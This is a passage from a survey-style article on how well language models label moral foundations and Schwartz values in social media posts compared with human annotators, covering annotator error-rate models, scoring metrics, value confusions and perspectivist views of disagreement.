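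For a yes-or-no label, each annotator has two error rates. The miss rate is how often they answer "no" when the foundation is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "yes" when it is absent. Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, judge whether each of 100 posts expresses loyalty.

| A | B | C | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
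| no | yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | no | 70 |

The calculation can start from the majority vote, by which 22 posts express loyalty. A answered "no" to one of those 22, so A's miss rate is 4.5%. A answered "yes" to four of the other 78, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. B has the same rates. C missed ten of the 22, or 45%, but had no false alarms.

These rates then give each post a new label, this time a probability. For a post that only A marked, the calculation multiplies the share of posts with or without loyalty by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did:

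loyalty present: 0.22 × 0.955 × 0.045 × 0.455 = 0.0043

loyalty absent: 0.78 × 0.051 × 0.949 × 1 = 0.0378

The probability that the post expresses loyalty is 0.0043 / (0.0043 + 0.0378), or about 10%. If C had B's error rates, the probability would be about 1%. C's "no" lowers the probability less because C often misses loyalty. The next round recalculates each annotator's error rates, counting this post as one-tenth of a post with loyalty, and then updates the probabilities. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

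Modelling annotators' errors can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which a category applies to 20% of items, and two of three annotators assign it to an item. Those two have false-alarm rates of 40% and 30%, while the annotator who disagrees misses only 10% of true cases. The probability that the category applies to the item is just 11%.

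The method needs a prior belief that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without it, the method could fit the annotators' answers equally well by reversing every label and treating every annotator as nearly always mistaken.

### Ranking language models among the annotators

Skórski and Landowska applied a version of this method to all three collections in their second study, *Beyond Human Judgment*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick whether each text expressed each foundation. They then added one model at a time to the pool of annotators and estimated each annotator's error rates. The table shows averages over the five foundations.

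| Collection | Sonnet 4, misses | Average person, misses | Sonnet 4, false alarms | Average person, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 12% | 51% | 24% | 8% |
| Reddit | 10% | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| News | 29% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

Skórski and Landowska ranked human annotators and language models together by balanced accuracy, which averages how often each marked a foundation that was present and how often each left an absent one unmarked. The models typically ranked in the top quarter. On Reddit, where the pool had six people, Sonnet 4 came first for care, authority and purity and second for fairness and loyalty. The models did worse at judging whether a comment had any moral content, with Sonnet 4 in the middle of the pool and the other two models last.

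Balanced accuracy favours an annotator who marks rare foundations freely. On Reddit, Sonnet 4 missed 9% of the comments expressing loyalty and wrongly marked 20% of the others, while the average person missed 52% and wrongly marked 5%. If 100 of 1,000 comments express loyalty, Sonnet 4 finds 91 of them and wrongly marks about 176 others. The average person finds 48 and wrongly marks 49. Sonnet 4 has a balanced accuracy of 86%, against the average person's 71%, but makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Their F1 scores would be almost the same, at about 0.50 and 0.49. Which is the better annotator depends on whether missing an appeal to loyalty matters more than marking one that isn't there.

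### How the same model went from missing half to missing a tenth

Sonnet 4 missed 52% of the labels on Reddit in the first study and 10% in the second, although both used the same collection. The main difference between the studies is the reference, but Sonnet 4's answers changed too. The rates in the first study imply that it marked loyalty in about 14% of Reddit comments. In the second, it must have marked loyalty in at least 19.5%, because it did so in 19.5% of the comments without loyalty and in a much larger share of those with it. The wording of the prompt may have caused this change, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of the reference.

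A calculation can isolate it. Suppose loyalty is present in 10% of comments. People miss it in half of those comments and wrongly mark it in 5% of the others, while a language model misses it in 10% and wrongly marks it in 20%. These numbers are close to the estimates for Reddit. Now suppose one of three people marks loyalty in a particular comment.

| How the label is decided | If the language model also marks loyalty | If the language model does not |
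|---|---|---|
| Any one person is enough | present, so the model is right | present, so the model has missed it |
| Majority of the three people | absent, so the model has a false alarm | absent, so the model is right |
| Estimated from everyone's error rates | 58% likely to be present | 4% likely to be present |

With estimated error rates, the language model's own answer determines which label is more likely, and in both cases that label matches its answer. The method treats the model as an informative annotator because its answers fit the overall pattern, so this isn't a mistake. But it makes the model's high ranking less independent of its own answers than it looks. A stricter test would estimate the labels from people's answers alone and then score the model against them.

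The language model's influence is probably greatest on the news passages, where most labels rest on the answers of one person and the model. It also matters in the Twitter collection, where *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so their answers alone can't show which group is more accurate. A language model that labels every tweet lets the groups be compared, but the comparison then depends on the model's answers.

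Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, used a third reference for the Reddit comments. They left out comments on French politics, where agreement was low, and removed those with only one annotator, uncertain annotators or contradictory labels. They took the majority vote as the reference for the remaining 5,594 comments. With the better of two prompting methods, GPT-4 found 70% of the majority's labels, but 52% of the labels it assigned lacked majority support. By this standard, its main fault was assigning labels too often, as in the tests on Schwartz values. GPT-4 is an older model than Sonnet 4, and the comments were easier, so the reference is again not the only difference.

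### A 2026 test of fine-tuned and prompted models

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, found that fine-tuned models still led on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections. They built CHARM by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 30% of the usual training data plus tweets in which people had highlighted the words behind their judgements. They compared it with Mformer, an earlier fine-tuned classifier, and with two prompted systems. One was Qwen2.5-32B with a direct prompt, and the other used Chen and colleagues' joint prompt, which covers all the foundations at once. The table shows F1 scores.

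| Test | CHARM | Mformer | Joint prompt | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Reddit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| News | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Psychologists' scenarios | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The models' ranking changed on 132 short scenarios that psychologists wrote to show violations of particular foundations. Neither fine-tuned model had trained on these scenarios, and Qwen did best. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on concrete, opinionated posts prepares a model less well for more abstract material. The scenarios also have an intended answer, so learning how readily a certain group of annotators marks each foundation helps a model little. Both explanations fit the earlier finding that DeBERTa lost most of its lead on a collection it hadn't trained on.

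### If there is no true label

Estimating annotators' error rates requires assuming that a foundation is either present in a post or absent, whatever readers think. The usual method also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that this assumption can fail, as when annotators all missed the same hard-to-identify names in a text. If three people overlook the same subtle appeal to loyalty, the method treats their answers as three separate pieces of evidence that loyalty is absent. If a language model correctly labelled that post as appealing to loyalty, its answer would probably be scored as a false positive.

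People and language models seem to find the same texts difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers on material from 14 political science papers. The models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts that the coders also disagreed about among themselves. Clarifying a vague definition reduced the disagreement, which suggests that some apparent mistakes come from the instructions.

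A Reddit comment in *Beyond Human Judgment* shows why the assumption of a true label matters. The commenter tells someone whose cat has been missing for a week to report the theft to the police. No annotator found any moral content in the comment, but Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the comment appeals to the police. Skórski and Landowska count this as a human oversight. But whether advice to call the police expresses respect for authority depends on how broadly one interprets that foundation, and a better estimate of the annotators' error rates would not resolve that question.

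Without a true label, a high "miss rate" means only that someone marks a foundation less often than the pool's overall pattern predicts. The estimates would still describe how people differ, but a high rank would not show greater skill.

Ren and colleagues tested how well such differences can be predicted. They trained a classifier on the Twitter collection to predict each annotator's own label (virtue, vice or absent) for each foundation. When it made the same prediction for every annotator, its average F1 was 62.6 out of 100. The score rose to 66.8 when the classifier could learn how readily each person gives each label, and to 72.8 when it could also learn how each person responds to different kinds of text. Error rates in the method of Dawid and Skene can represent how readily each person gives each label, but not how they respond to different kinds of text, because the method uses only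 the annotators' answers. The version that scored 72.8 was much worse at predicting the combined label when the team averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labelled tweets on the topic.

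## Which values models recover, and which they confuse

In X posts, the fine-tuned GPT-4o has its largest error on caring, which is part of the broader value of benevolence. In VKontakte posts, GPT-4 agrees best with experts on benevolence. These results are compatible because people see both values often. A common value leaves more room for errors in scale points, but it also makes a high F1 easier to reach. A fair comparison between values has to account for how common each one is.

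### Nineteen values in X posts

For each value, the table gives the average error of an individual reader and of the fine-tuned model, on the 0 to 6 scale. Epstein and colleagues also published readers' average ratings for two groups of posts: those that GPT-4o had scored 4 or more for the value before fine-tuning, and all the others.

| Value | Person's error | Model's error | Model's error as a share of a person's | Readers' average, posts GPT-4o picked | Readers' average, other posts |
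|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.03 | 63% | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 0.97 | 60% | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 0.92 | 61% | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Universal concern | 1.39 | 0.87 | 62% | 2.45 | 0.85 |
| Hedonism | 1.33 | 0.93 | 70% | 2.46 | 0.96 |
| Face | 1.21 | 0.92 | 76% | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| Tolerance | 1.21 | 0.74 | 61% | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Societal security | 1.21 | 0.78 | 65% | 1.39 | 0.65 |
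| Conformity to rules | 1.18 | 0.74 | 63% | 1.99 | 0.62 |
| Tradition | 1.17 | 0.78 | 66% | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Self-direction in action | 1.12 | 0.82 | 74% | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| Self-direction in thought | 1.10 | 0.80 | 72% | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 1.05 | 0.70 | 67% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Achievement | 1.01 | 0.75 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | 0.96 | 0.73 | 76% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 0.50 | 67% | 3.08 | 0.47 |
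| Resources | 0.69 | 0.60 | 86% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.57 | 87% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The size of the errors mostly reflects how readily readers see each value. Ranking the values by the last column gives almost the same order as ranking them by a person's error (a rank correlation of 0.95) or the model's (0.93). Caring and humility have the largest errors. Personal security has the smallest, but this doesn't show that it is easy to recognise.

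How the model compares with a person also depends on how common the value is. The model's error is about 60% of a person's for humility but 95% for personal security. The model can't improve much on a person when the consensus is nearly always 0 and most people answer 0 too. The error of the few-shot labeller from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues was also lower relative to a person's for humility (92%) than for personal security (137%).

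The model's advantage on humility may not come from recognising humility. Suppose 60% of humility ratings are 0 and the rest are spread evenly from 1 to 6, which roughly fits both the average rating and a person's average error. A program that always answered 1 would then have an error of about 0.8 against the average of six readers if the ratings were unrelated to the posts, and about 1.0 if two readers' ratings correlated at 0.2 across posts. The fine-tuned model's error of 0.97 falls within this range.

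The gap between the last two columns is better evidence that the model recognizes a value, because a program that ignored the posts would produce no gap. The gap, measured for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, is largest for preservation of nature, at 2.6 points, followed by universal concern, hedonism, conformity to rules and caring, all at 1.3 points or more. GPT-4o was therefore fairly good at picking out posts in which readers saw caring, even though caring has the largest error in the table.

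GPT-4o barely recognised humility, dominance and interpersonal conformity. Humility's gap was the only one that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The gaps for dominance and interpersonal conformity were just 0.10 and 0.16 points, and they reached significance because the sample was large.

One plausible reason is that preservation of nature has its own subject matter, such as forests, animals and pollution, which a model can identify from the words of a post. Humility, dominance and interpersonal conformity concern how people see themselves and treat each other, so a post on almost any topic can express them. For humility, the difference between Schwartz's definition and the everyday meaning probably adds to the mismatch.

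### Ten values in VKontakte posts

Milkova and Rudnev report results by value for both rounds of expert labelling. Experts could assign only one value per post in the first round and several in the later one. The F1 scores compare GPT-4's majority answer with the experts' majority label. The last four rows show results for whole domains.

| Value or domain | Experts' kappa, one value at a time | GPT-4's F1, one value at a time | Experts' kappa, several values allowed | GPT-4's F1, several values allowed |
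|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Achievement | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Security | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Self-direction | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Universalism | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Stimulation | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Conformity | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
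| Power | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| *Self-Transcendence* | | | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| *Self-Enhancement* | | | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| *Openness to Change* | | | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| *Conservation* | | | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Milkova and Rudnev conclude that GPT-4 tends to disagree with the experts about the same values on which the experts disagree among themselves. Two values from the second round fit this conclusion. Conformity had the lowest kappa among the experts and one of the lowest F1 scores for GPT-4, while benevolence scored high on both. Hedonism and tradition don't fit, because the experts agreed on them more than on any other value except benevolence, yet GPT-4's F1 was only 0.34 for hedonism and 0.43 for tradition.

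Disagreement among experts explains GPT-4's failures only partly, at best. Across all ten values, the rank correlation between the experts' kappa and GPT-4's F1 is 0.44 in the first round and 0.61 in the second, but with so few values, either correlation could be due to chance. Conformity also doesn't fit the pattern in the first round, because the experts agreed on it barely more than chance would predict, yet GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.57.

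Tradition shows how much a value's score depends on the procedure. When experts judged one value at a time, tradition had the highest F1 of all ten values, and its F1 was 0.83 if GPT-4 had to find the value in at least four of five attempts. When experts could assign several values, its F1 was below average, although they agreed on tradition much more than when they judged one value at a time.

A likely reason is that tradition was less common in the second set of posts. The published scores imply that most of the experts saw tradition in 40 of the 200 posts in the first round, and that GPT-4 found 34 of these but also wrongly labelled 17 other posts as tradition. If only 5% of posts expressed tradition and GPT-4 made errors at the same rates, its wrong tradition labels would outnumber its correct ones by more than two to one, and F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.44. The same calculation lowers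 hedonism from 0.62 to 0.38. Both results are close to the actual second-round scores, but the explanation works only if the two values were that rare in the second round. The change of posts and experts may also have contributed.

In the first round, GPT-4 over-attributed self-direction, stimulation and universalism. It found self-direction in 143 of 200 posts, while most of the experts saw it in 41. The numbers were 85 and 25 for stimulation, and 73 and 14 for universalism. These three values account for 223 of the 423 labels that most of the experts did not support. GPT-4 was much closer to the experts on tradition, with 51 posts against 40.

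Benevolence has a high F1 partly because it is common. A program that assigned benevolence to every post would have had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.13 for one that assigned universalism to every post. In the first round, GPT-4 assigned benevolence to 51 of the 123 posts in which most of the experts did not see it. That is a false-alarm rate of 41%, compared with 11% for tradition.

In the first round, GPT-4's five answers agreed with each other more on power than on any other value (a kappa of 0.76), but in the second round its agreement with experts, measured by F1, was lowest on power. The smaller classifier trained on GPT-4's labels did even worse, with an F1 of 0.21 for power and 0.24 for conformity, but it matched the experts slightly better than GPT-4 did on benevolence, with an F1 of 0.78.

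### The drift towards Openness to Change

Self-direction and stimulation, two of the values that GPT-4 over-attributed most, both belong to Openness to Change. Milkova and Rudnev looked at posts for which GPT-4 chose none of the domains that most of the experts chose. GPT-4 assigned Openness to Change to 31 of the 314 posts in which the experts saw Conservation (10%), 60 of the 592 in which they saw Self-Transcendence (10%) and 12 of the 145 in which they saw Self-Enhancement (8%). There were fewer mismatches in the opposite direction, 14 among the 335 posts in which the experts saw Openness to Change.

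The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels was further off, assigning Openness to Change to 16% of the Conservation posts and 12% of the Self-Transcendence posts.

Milkova and Rudnev found three recurring themes in these posts:

- **Health.** Some people wrote that they badly wanted to be healthy or that they followed a healthy lifestyle. The experts chose a Conservation value, on the assumption that the writers feared illness. GPT-4 seems to have read the posts as being about fitness or self-improvement.
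- **Endurance.** Other posts described exhaustion or a struggle to get through hard times, such as a woman who smiles to keep from crying and only wants not to break. The experts saw an attempt to preserve stability, while GPT-4 probably saw a chance for personal growth.
- **Attachment.** In a third group, people wrote about closeness or loyalty, for example about wanting to talk heart-to-heart with someone all night. The experts chose Self-Transcendence, while GPT-4 seems to have focused on the language of personal reflection.

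The researchers inferred GPT-4's reasons from its labels, and the experts' readings also sometimes go beyond the words of the posts. A wish to be healthy mentions neither fear nor growth, so it is hard to say which reading is right. The labeling mistakes are clearer in the attachment posts. In one, the writer tells someone who left that the writer never betrayed anyone. This fits dependability, which includes loyalty to people one is close to, much better than independence or novelty.

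The counts also don't show whether GPT-4 is particularly prone to mistaking security or loyalty for Openness to Change. A model that assigns self-direction, an Openness to Change value, to most posts will also assign it to many posts about security or loyalty.

### Scoring by domain

When scoring is by domain, confusing two values in the same domain, such as tradition and conformity, doesn't count as an error. GPT-4's F1 is above 0.5 for all four domains but below 0.5 for eight of the ten individual values.

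Part of this gain comes from domains being more common than single values, and the size of that part differs by domain. A program that assigned Self-Transcendence to every post would have an F1 of 0.74, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.75. Assigning each of the other domains to every post would give an F1 of 0.50 for Openness to Change, 0.48 for Conservation and 0.25 for Self-Enhancement. GPT-4's advantage over this method is largest for Self-Enhancement, where its F1 is 0.62.

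GPT-4's labels for Self-Transcendence are still more useful than labelling every post "yes" if they distinguish posts that express it from posts that don't, but F1 alone can't show whether they do. Scoring by domain also doesn't remove the drift towards Openness to Change, because that drift moves posts from one domain to another.

### A test for directed confusions

A directed confusion is a tendency to mistake one particular value for another, rather than to overuse a label in general. In July 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues tested for these confusions by asking each model to rank the three most prominent values in each of their 1,000 Russian texts. They excluded one of the 21 model runs from the error analysis because more than 40% of its answers were unusable. In the other 20, the first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of the texts on average, and one of the three choices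 matched it for 89.2%.

To see how often each confusion would occur by chance, the team shuffled each run's wrong answers 10,000 times among the texts the model had misread. Each shuffle preserved the number of misread texts for each value and the number of times the model gave each wrong answer. Suppose a model misreads 100 texts, 40 of which express universalism, and 20 of its wrong answers are "benevolence". By chance, about eight of those 20 answers would fall on universalism texts. If 18 do, the model is specifically mistaking universalism for benevolence.

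With ten values, there are 90 ways to mistake one value for another, counting each direction separately. Sixteen of these confusions were significantly more common than chance after a correction for the number of tests, and eight of the sixteen were also consistent across the 20 runs. The table shows four of the eight. The team examined texts that at least half of the runs had misread in the same way to describe the typical shift in meaning.

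| Reference value | Models' answer | How often | In reverse | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | from concern for everyone to care between individuals |
| Stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | from novelty or excitement to pleasure |
| Conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% | from following a rule to the safety it brings |
| Tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | from inherited custom to obedience |

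The models also tended to mistake security for power, reading protective control as domination. They did this 4.28 times as often as chance would predict. Only mistaking tradition for conformity had a higher ratio, at 4.48. When they mistook achievement for self-direction, they focused on a person's independent effort and overlooked the goal.

The models confused stimulation and hedonism about equally in both directions, which suggests the border between them is unclear. The other three confusions in the table run almost entirely one way. The models identified universalism in only 47.5% of the texts with that reference label, and more than half of their other answers for those texts were "benevolence". When they answered "universalism", they were right 83% of the time. Tradition shows the same pattern, with a recall of 60.5% and a precision of 90.7%. Recall was highest for benevolence, at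 81.8%.

The names of the values may explain part of the one-way confusion. The prompt was in Russian but gave the value names in English without definitions, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Benevolence ordinarily means kindness towards anyone, but Schwartz restricts it to people one is close to. A model using the everyday meaning could therefore label help for strangers as benevolence.

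About half of the wrong first choices (50.9%) were neighbours of the reference value on the value circle, compared with 24.4% expected by chance. Only 6.4% were on the opposite side, compared with 10.8% by chance. When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, the reference value was its second or third choice in 87.5% of cases, so in many of these errors the model ranked two plausible values in the wrong order.

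#### How far the reference labels can be trusted

Two language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the texts and the reference labels. They agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama labelled as power, but on only 23% of those it labelled as universalism and 19% of those it labelled as stimulation. Other models' "errors" are therefore disagreements with labels that these two happened to agree on.

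All eight confusions persisted in the 611 texts for which both annotators had chosen the reference value, and the models were only slightly more accurate on those texts, at 70.6%. Most of the models' mistakes therefore don't simply result from reference labels that people reject. Confusions may be more common in ordinary posts, which are less clear-cut.

#### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model specialised for programming, answered "benevolence" for 80% of the universalism texts. SOLAR-10.7B mistook hedonism for stimulation in 71% of the hedonism texts, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake in 66% of the stimulation texts. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, made most of these mistakes comparatively rarely. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families.

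#### Distorted domain totals

When Chetvergov and colleagues scored only whether models chose the right domain, average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.0%. Of the wrong first choices, 55.5% were also in the wrong domain. That is lower than the roughly 82% expected from picking wrong values at random, but enough to distort the totals.

Openness to Change made up 30.1% of the reference labels but 35.0% of the models' answers. Conservation made up less of the models' answers than of the reference labels (26.9% against 29.9%), as did Self-Transcendence (18.2% against 20.0%), while Self-Enhancement's share was nearly the same. Mistaking universalism for benevolence doesn't affect these totals, because both belong to Self-Transcendence, but mistaking achievement for self-direction moves a text from Self-Enhancement to Openness to Change. The team counted hedonism, which lies on the border between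 those two domains, as Openness to Change, and this choice also affects the size of that domain's excess.

### Patterns that recur and patterns that depend on the test

The drift towards Openness to Change appears in both Russian studies, even though they used different models, texts and reference labels. In the VKontakte study, it could have come from GPT-4's tendency to assign extra values. But Chetvergov's models had only one first choice per text, so each extra Openness to Change answer replaced another value. A low threshold for assigning values is therefore not enough to explain the drift, though a general tendency to choose labels such as "self-direction" could still produce it.

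The evidence in English is less direct. GPT-4o readily found stimulation and hedonism in people's X feeds, which would fit the same drift, but readers also saw hedonism fairly often.

Humility and interpersonal conformity were also hard for models on another kind of English text. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested three zero-shot models and two smaller, trained classifiers on sentences from the news articles and party manifestos in *ValuesML*. Every model's F1 was below 0.18 on humility, interpersonal conformity and self-direction in thought, whatever additional information it received. Humility occurs in only 0.24% of the sentences, so its scores are very uncertain. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores on the other two, since hedonism and tolerance are rarer than either but are not among the three hardest values.

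Results for universalism and tradition depend on how the question is asked. When GPT-4 could give a separate answer for each value, it found universalism in five times as many VKontakte posts as the experts did. When Chetvergov's models had to choose one main value, only 5.8% of their answers were "universalism", although it was the reference label for 10% of the texts. Similarly, GPT-4 slightly overused tradition, while Chetvergov's models underused it. These results are compatible because a model can readily identify universalism in a post and still rank benevolence above it.

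The finding that models mostly confuse neighbouring values is harder to compare across studies. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used the same English sentences and found that 51% of a trained classifier's wrong labels were opposite every correct value on the circle, while 19% were within two steps of a correct value. Each figure would be about 22% if wrong labels were spread evenly.

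This appears to be the reverse of the Russian result, but it may come from how the measure treats sentences that express no value. About half of the sentences are like this, and because they have no correct value, any label on them is trivially opposite to every correct value. If the 51% includes these labels, it is weak evidence about which values the classifier confuses. Another measure in the same study supports the opposite conclusion, as the classifier confused values slightly more often when they were closer together (a correlation of −0.14 between distance and confusion).

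Describing the circle of values to a model did not help it choose the right ones. When Yeste and Rosso told Qwen2.5-72B that neighbouring values are usually compatible and opposite ones usually conflict, it assigned more values per sentence (1.50 on average, up from 1.07), further above the experts' average of 0.58. Its F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240.

Information about how particular values differ was more useful. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes that define the values, give advice on labelling them and contrast similar ones, such as caring and universal concern. For each sentence, a search program added the two most relevant notes to the prompt. This raised the zero-shot models' F1 by 0.02 to 0.03, even though the prompt already defined every value. Two randomly chosen notes gave Gemma 3 12B little or no benefit, so the improvement came mainly from the notes' relevance. This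 fits the improvement Milkova and Rudnev got from calibrating their prompts.

Such notes can also create new errors. In one news article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. A trained classifier that saw only this sentence gave it the label "caring". When it also received the rest of the article and two notes about societal security, it correctly chose "societal security". In another sentence from the article, an official admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The classifier had correctly labelled this sentence "conformity to rules", but with the notes it wrongly added "societal security".

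## Predicting what an individual reader sees in a post

Calling a model's label an error assumes that the reference label is right for every reader. Epstein and colleagues reject this assumption for values. They adopt perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators carry information and that researchers should model them instead of averaging them away. Their argument has four steps:

1. Readers disagree about the values in a post even after training.
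2. Their disagreements follow patterns that depend on who is reading.
3. No single label is therefore correct for everyone.
4. A model should therefore predict each reader's judgement.

Readers also disagree when they are tired or confused, and people who misunderstand a definition in the same way also form a pattern, so each step in the argument needs its own evidence. One can also accept only part of the conclusion. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which keeps every annotator's labels in the dataset, from strong perspectivism, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models. Keeping the labels makes sense if the disagreement might be informative, but training a model to reproduce each reader's labels is justified only if they are more than passing noise.

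### Why trained readers disagree

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works and trace disagreement to the text, the task and the annotator. A text may be ambiguous or lack context. A task may have unclear guidelines, or a scale with so many points that small differences in judgement produce different answers. Annotators may have different outlooks or make mistakes. Several of these causes were present in the X survey, which had short posts, a scale from 0 to 6 and nineteen abstract values to learn in one sitting.

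In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that a text may lack a correct label because the instructions leave too much open, or because reasonable people who fully understand the instructions still differ. These causes need different remedies, so if readers disagree because the instructions don't say whether to count the values of the post's author or those of the person described, the remedy is a clearer instruction rather than a model of each reader.

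Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the causes in a formula. If every text has one true rating, the rating that a person gives on a particular occasion is

observed rating = true rating + effect of the text's difficulty + the person's stable tendency + momentary noise

Another version of the formula allows the true rating to differ from person to person. The X annotators' single round of ratings gives some idea of whether a person generally rates high or low, but an unusual rating could reflect how that person read the post, or it could be a mistake.

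*Consistency is Key* measured how often people change their own labels. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, for four tasks that included recognising offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. Two people gave different labels 33.3% of the time, and one person changed their own label 25.8% of the time. If a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable tendency, momentary variation accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement between people. None of the tasks concerned values, so the share could be quite different for them.

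The team expected that low agreement between people but high self-consistency would indicate different perspectives, while low levels of both would indicate ambiguity or careless work. To test this, two researchers marked the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their marks had no significant relation to the agreement figures. The researchers also often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task). It seems that even trained people can't easily tell from a text why others disagree about it.

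Rechecking labels is another way to find careless mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained each label. They then accepted or rejected their own and each other's explained labels. Fewer pairs had more than one label after the annotators checked their own work, and fewer still after they checked each other's, though some variation remained. Epstein's annotators did not recheck their ratings, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would remain if they did.

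### Patterns in the disagreement

Epstein and colleagues tested whether people's own values affect the values they see in posts. For each of the nineteen values, they used regression to predict people's ratings of posts from the values they hold, their age and their party. Holding a value predicted seeing it in posts for eight of the nineteen: dominance, resources, achievement, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation and both kinds of security. The researchers suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read.

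Party mattered too, with Republicans more likely to see hedonism, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, humility and preservation of nature in a given post. Age made a detectable difference only for interpersonal conformity.

Chance is unlikely to explain the link between the values people hold and those they see in posts, because nineteen tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false link, and eight were found. The choice of posts is also an unlikely explanation, because the survey assigned them at random. A habit of choosing high numbers could connect people's answers about themselves with their ratings of posts, but it should do so for all nineteen values rather than only eight.

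But these links leave much of the disagreement unexplained. People differed most over caring, humility and dependability, none of which is among the eight values. With more than 32,000 annotations, even a weak link can be statistically significant, so the number of links is little evidence of their strength.

Ren and colleagues' classifier predicted moral-foundation labels better once it could learn each annotator's habits. They had far more data on each person, because their 23 annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average. To capture how readily each annotator gives each label, simply counting that person's labels worked about as well as having the classifier learn the tendency.

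The tendencies also differed by foundation. Two annotators favoured the vice label for care and avoided the virtue label, but for fairness one gave few virtue labels and the other gave many. Modelling individuals helped most for purity and authority, where F1 rose by 16.6 and 14.0 points, compared with 5.2 for fairness. Annotators agreed less on purity and authority than on fairness, so at least some of that disagreement was predictable.

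A reader's interpretation can be predictable and still be wrong. Chew and colleagues illustrate a stable tendency with two annotators who check factual claims. One of them sees the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures and marks it false twice. A model that learned to predict this annotator's answers would learn to reproduce a gap in the annotator's medical knowledge. Similarly, a reader who always used the everyday meaning of humility would be predictable but would not be following the survey's definition.

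### Two posts with two readings

Value labels can be compared with Schwartz's definitions, although they can't be checked against medical facts. The posts about the solar storm and the grateful athlete show how much this comparison helps.

The annotator who saw care for others in the storm post praised it for informing people about "world shifting weather events". The one who saw humility and an appreciation of nature called the northern lights "a good reminder of the beauty of earth". The post's text doesn't mention the northern lights, so this reader was responding partly to something the post brought to mind.

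Neither reading fits the definitions well. Schwartz defines humility as recognizing one's own insignificance. A storm from a sunspot cluster 16 times larger than Earth could well prompt that, but the comment is about beauty. Preservation of nature means protecting the environment rather than admiring it. Caring is about people one is close to, while the post informs everyone, which is nearer to universal concern. A strict expert might give the post low ratings for all these values and consider both readers mistaken.

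The athlete's post is harder to give a single label. One annotator wrote that "it's important to thank those who inspire us" and saw dependability and caring. The other wrote, "It is about his success." Both readings are reasonable, since joining a professional team is success by social standards and thanking a teacher in public shows loyalty to someone who helped. Neither comment suggests inattention.

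But the two readings are also compatible. A label with high ratings for caring, dependability and achievement would include what each annotator saw. The annotators may have differed over what stood out to them, and might have accepted each other's answers if asked.

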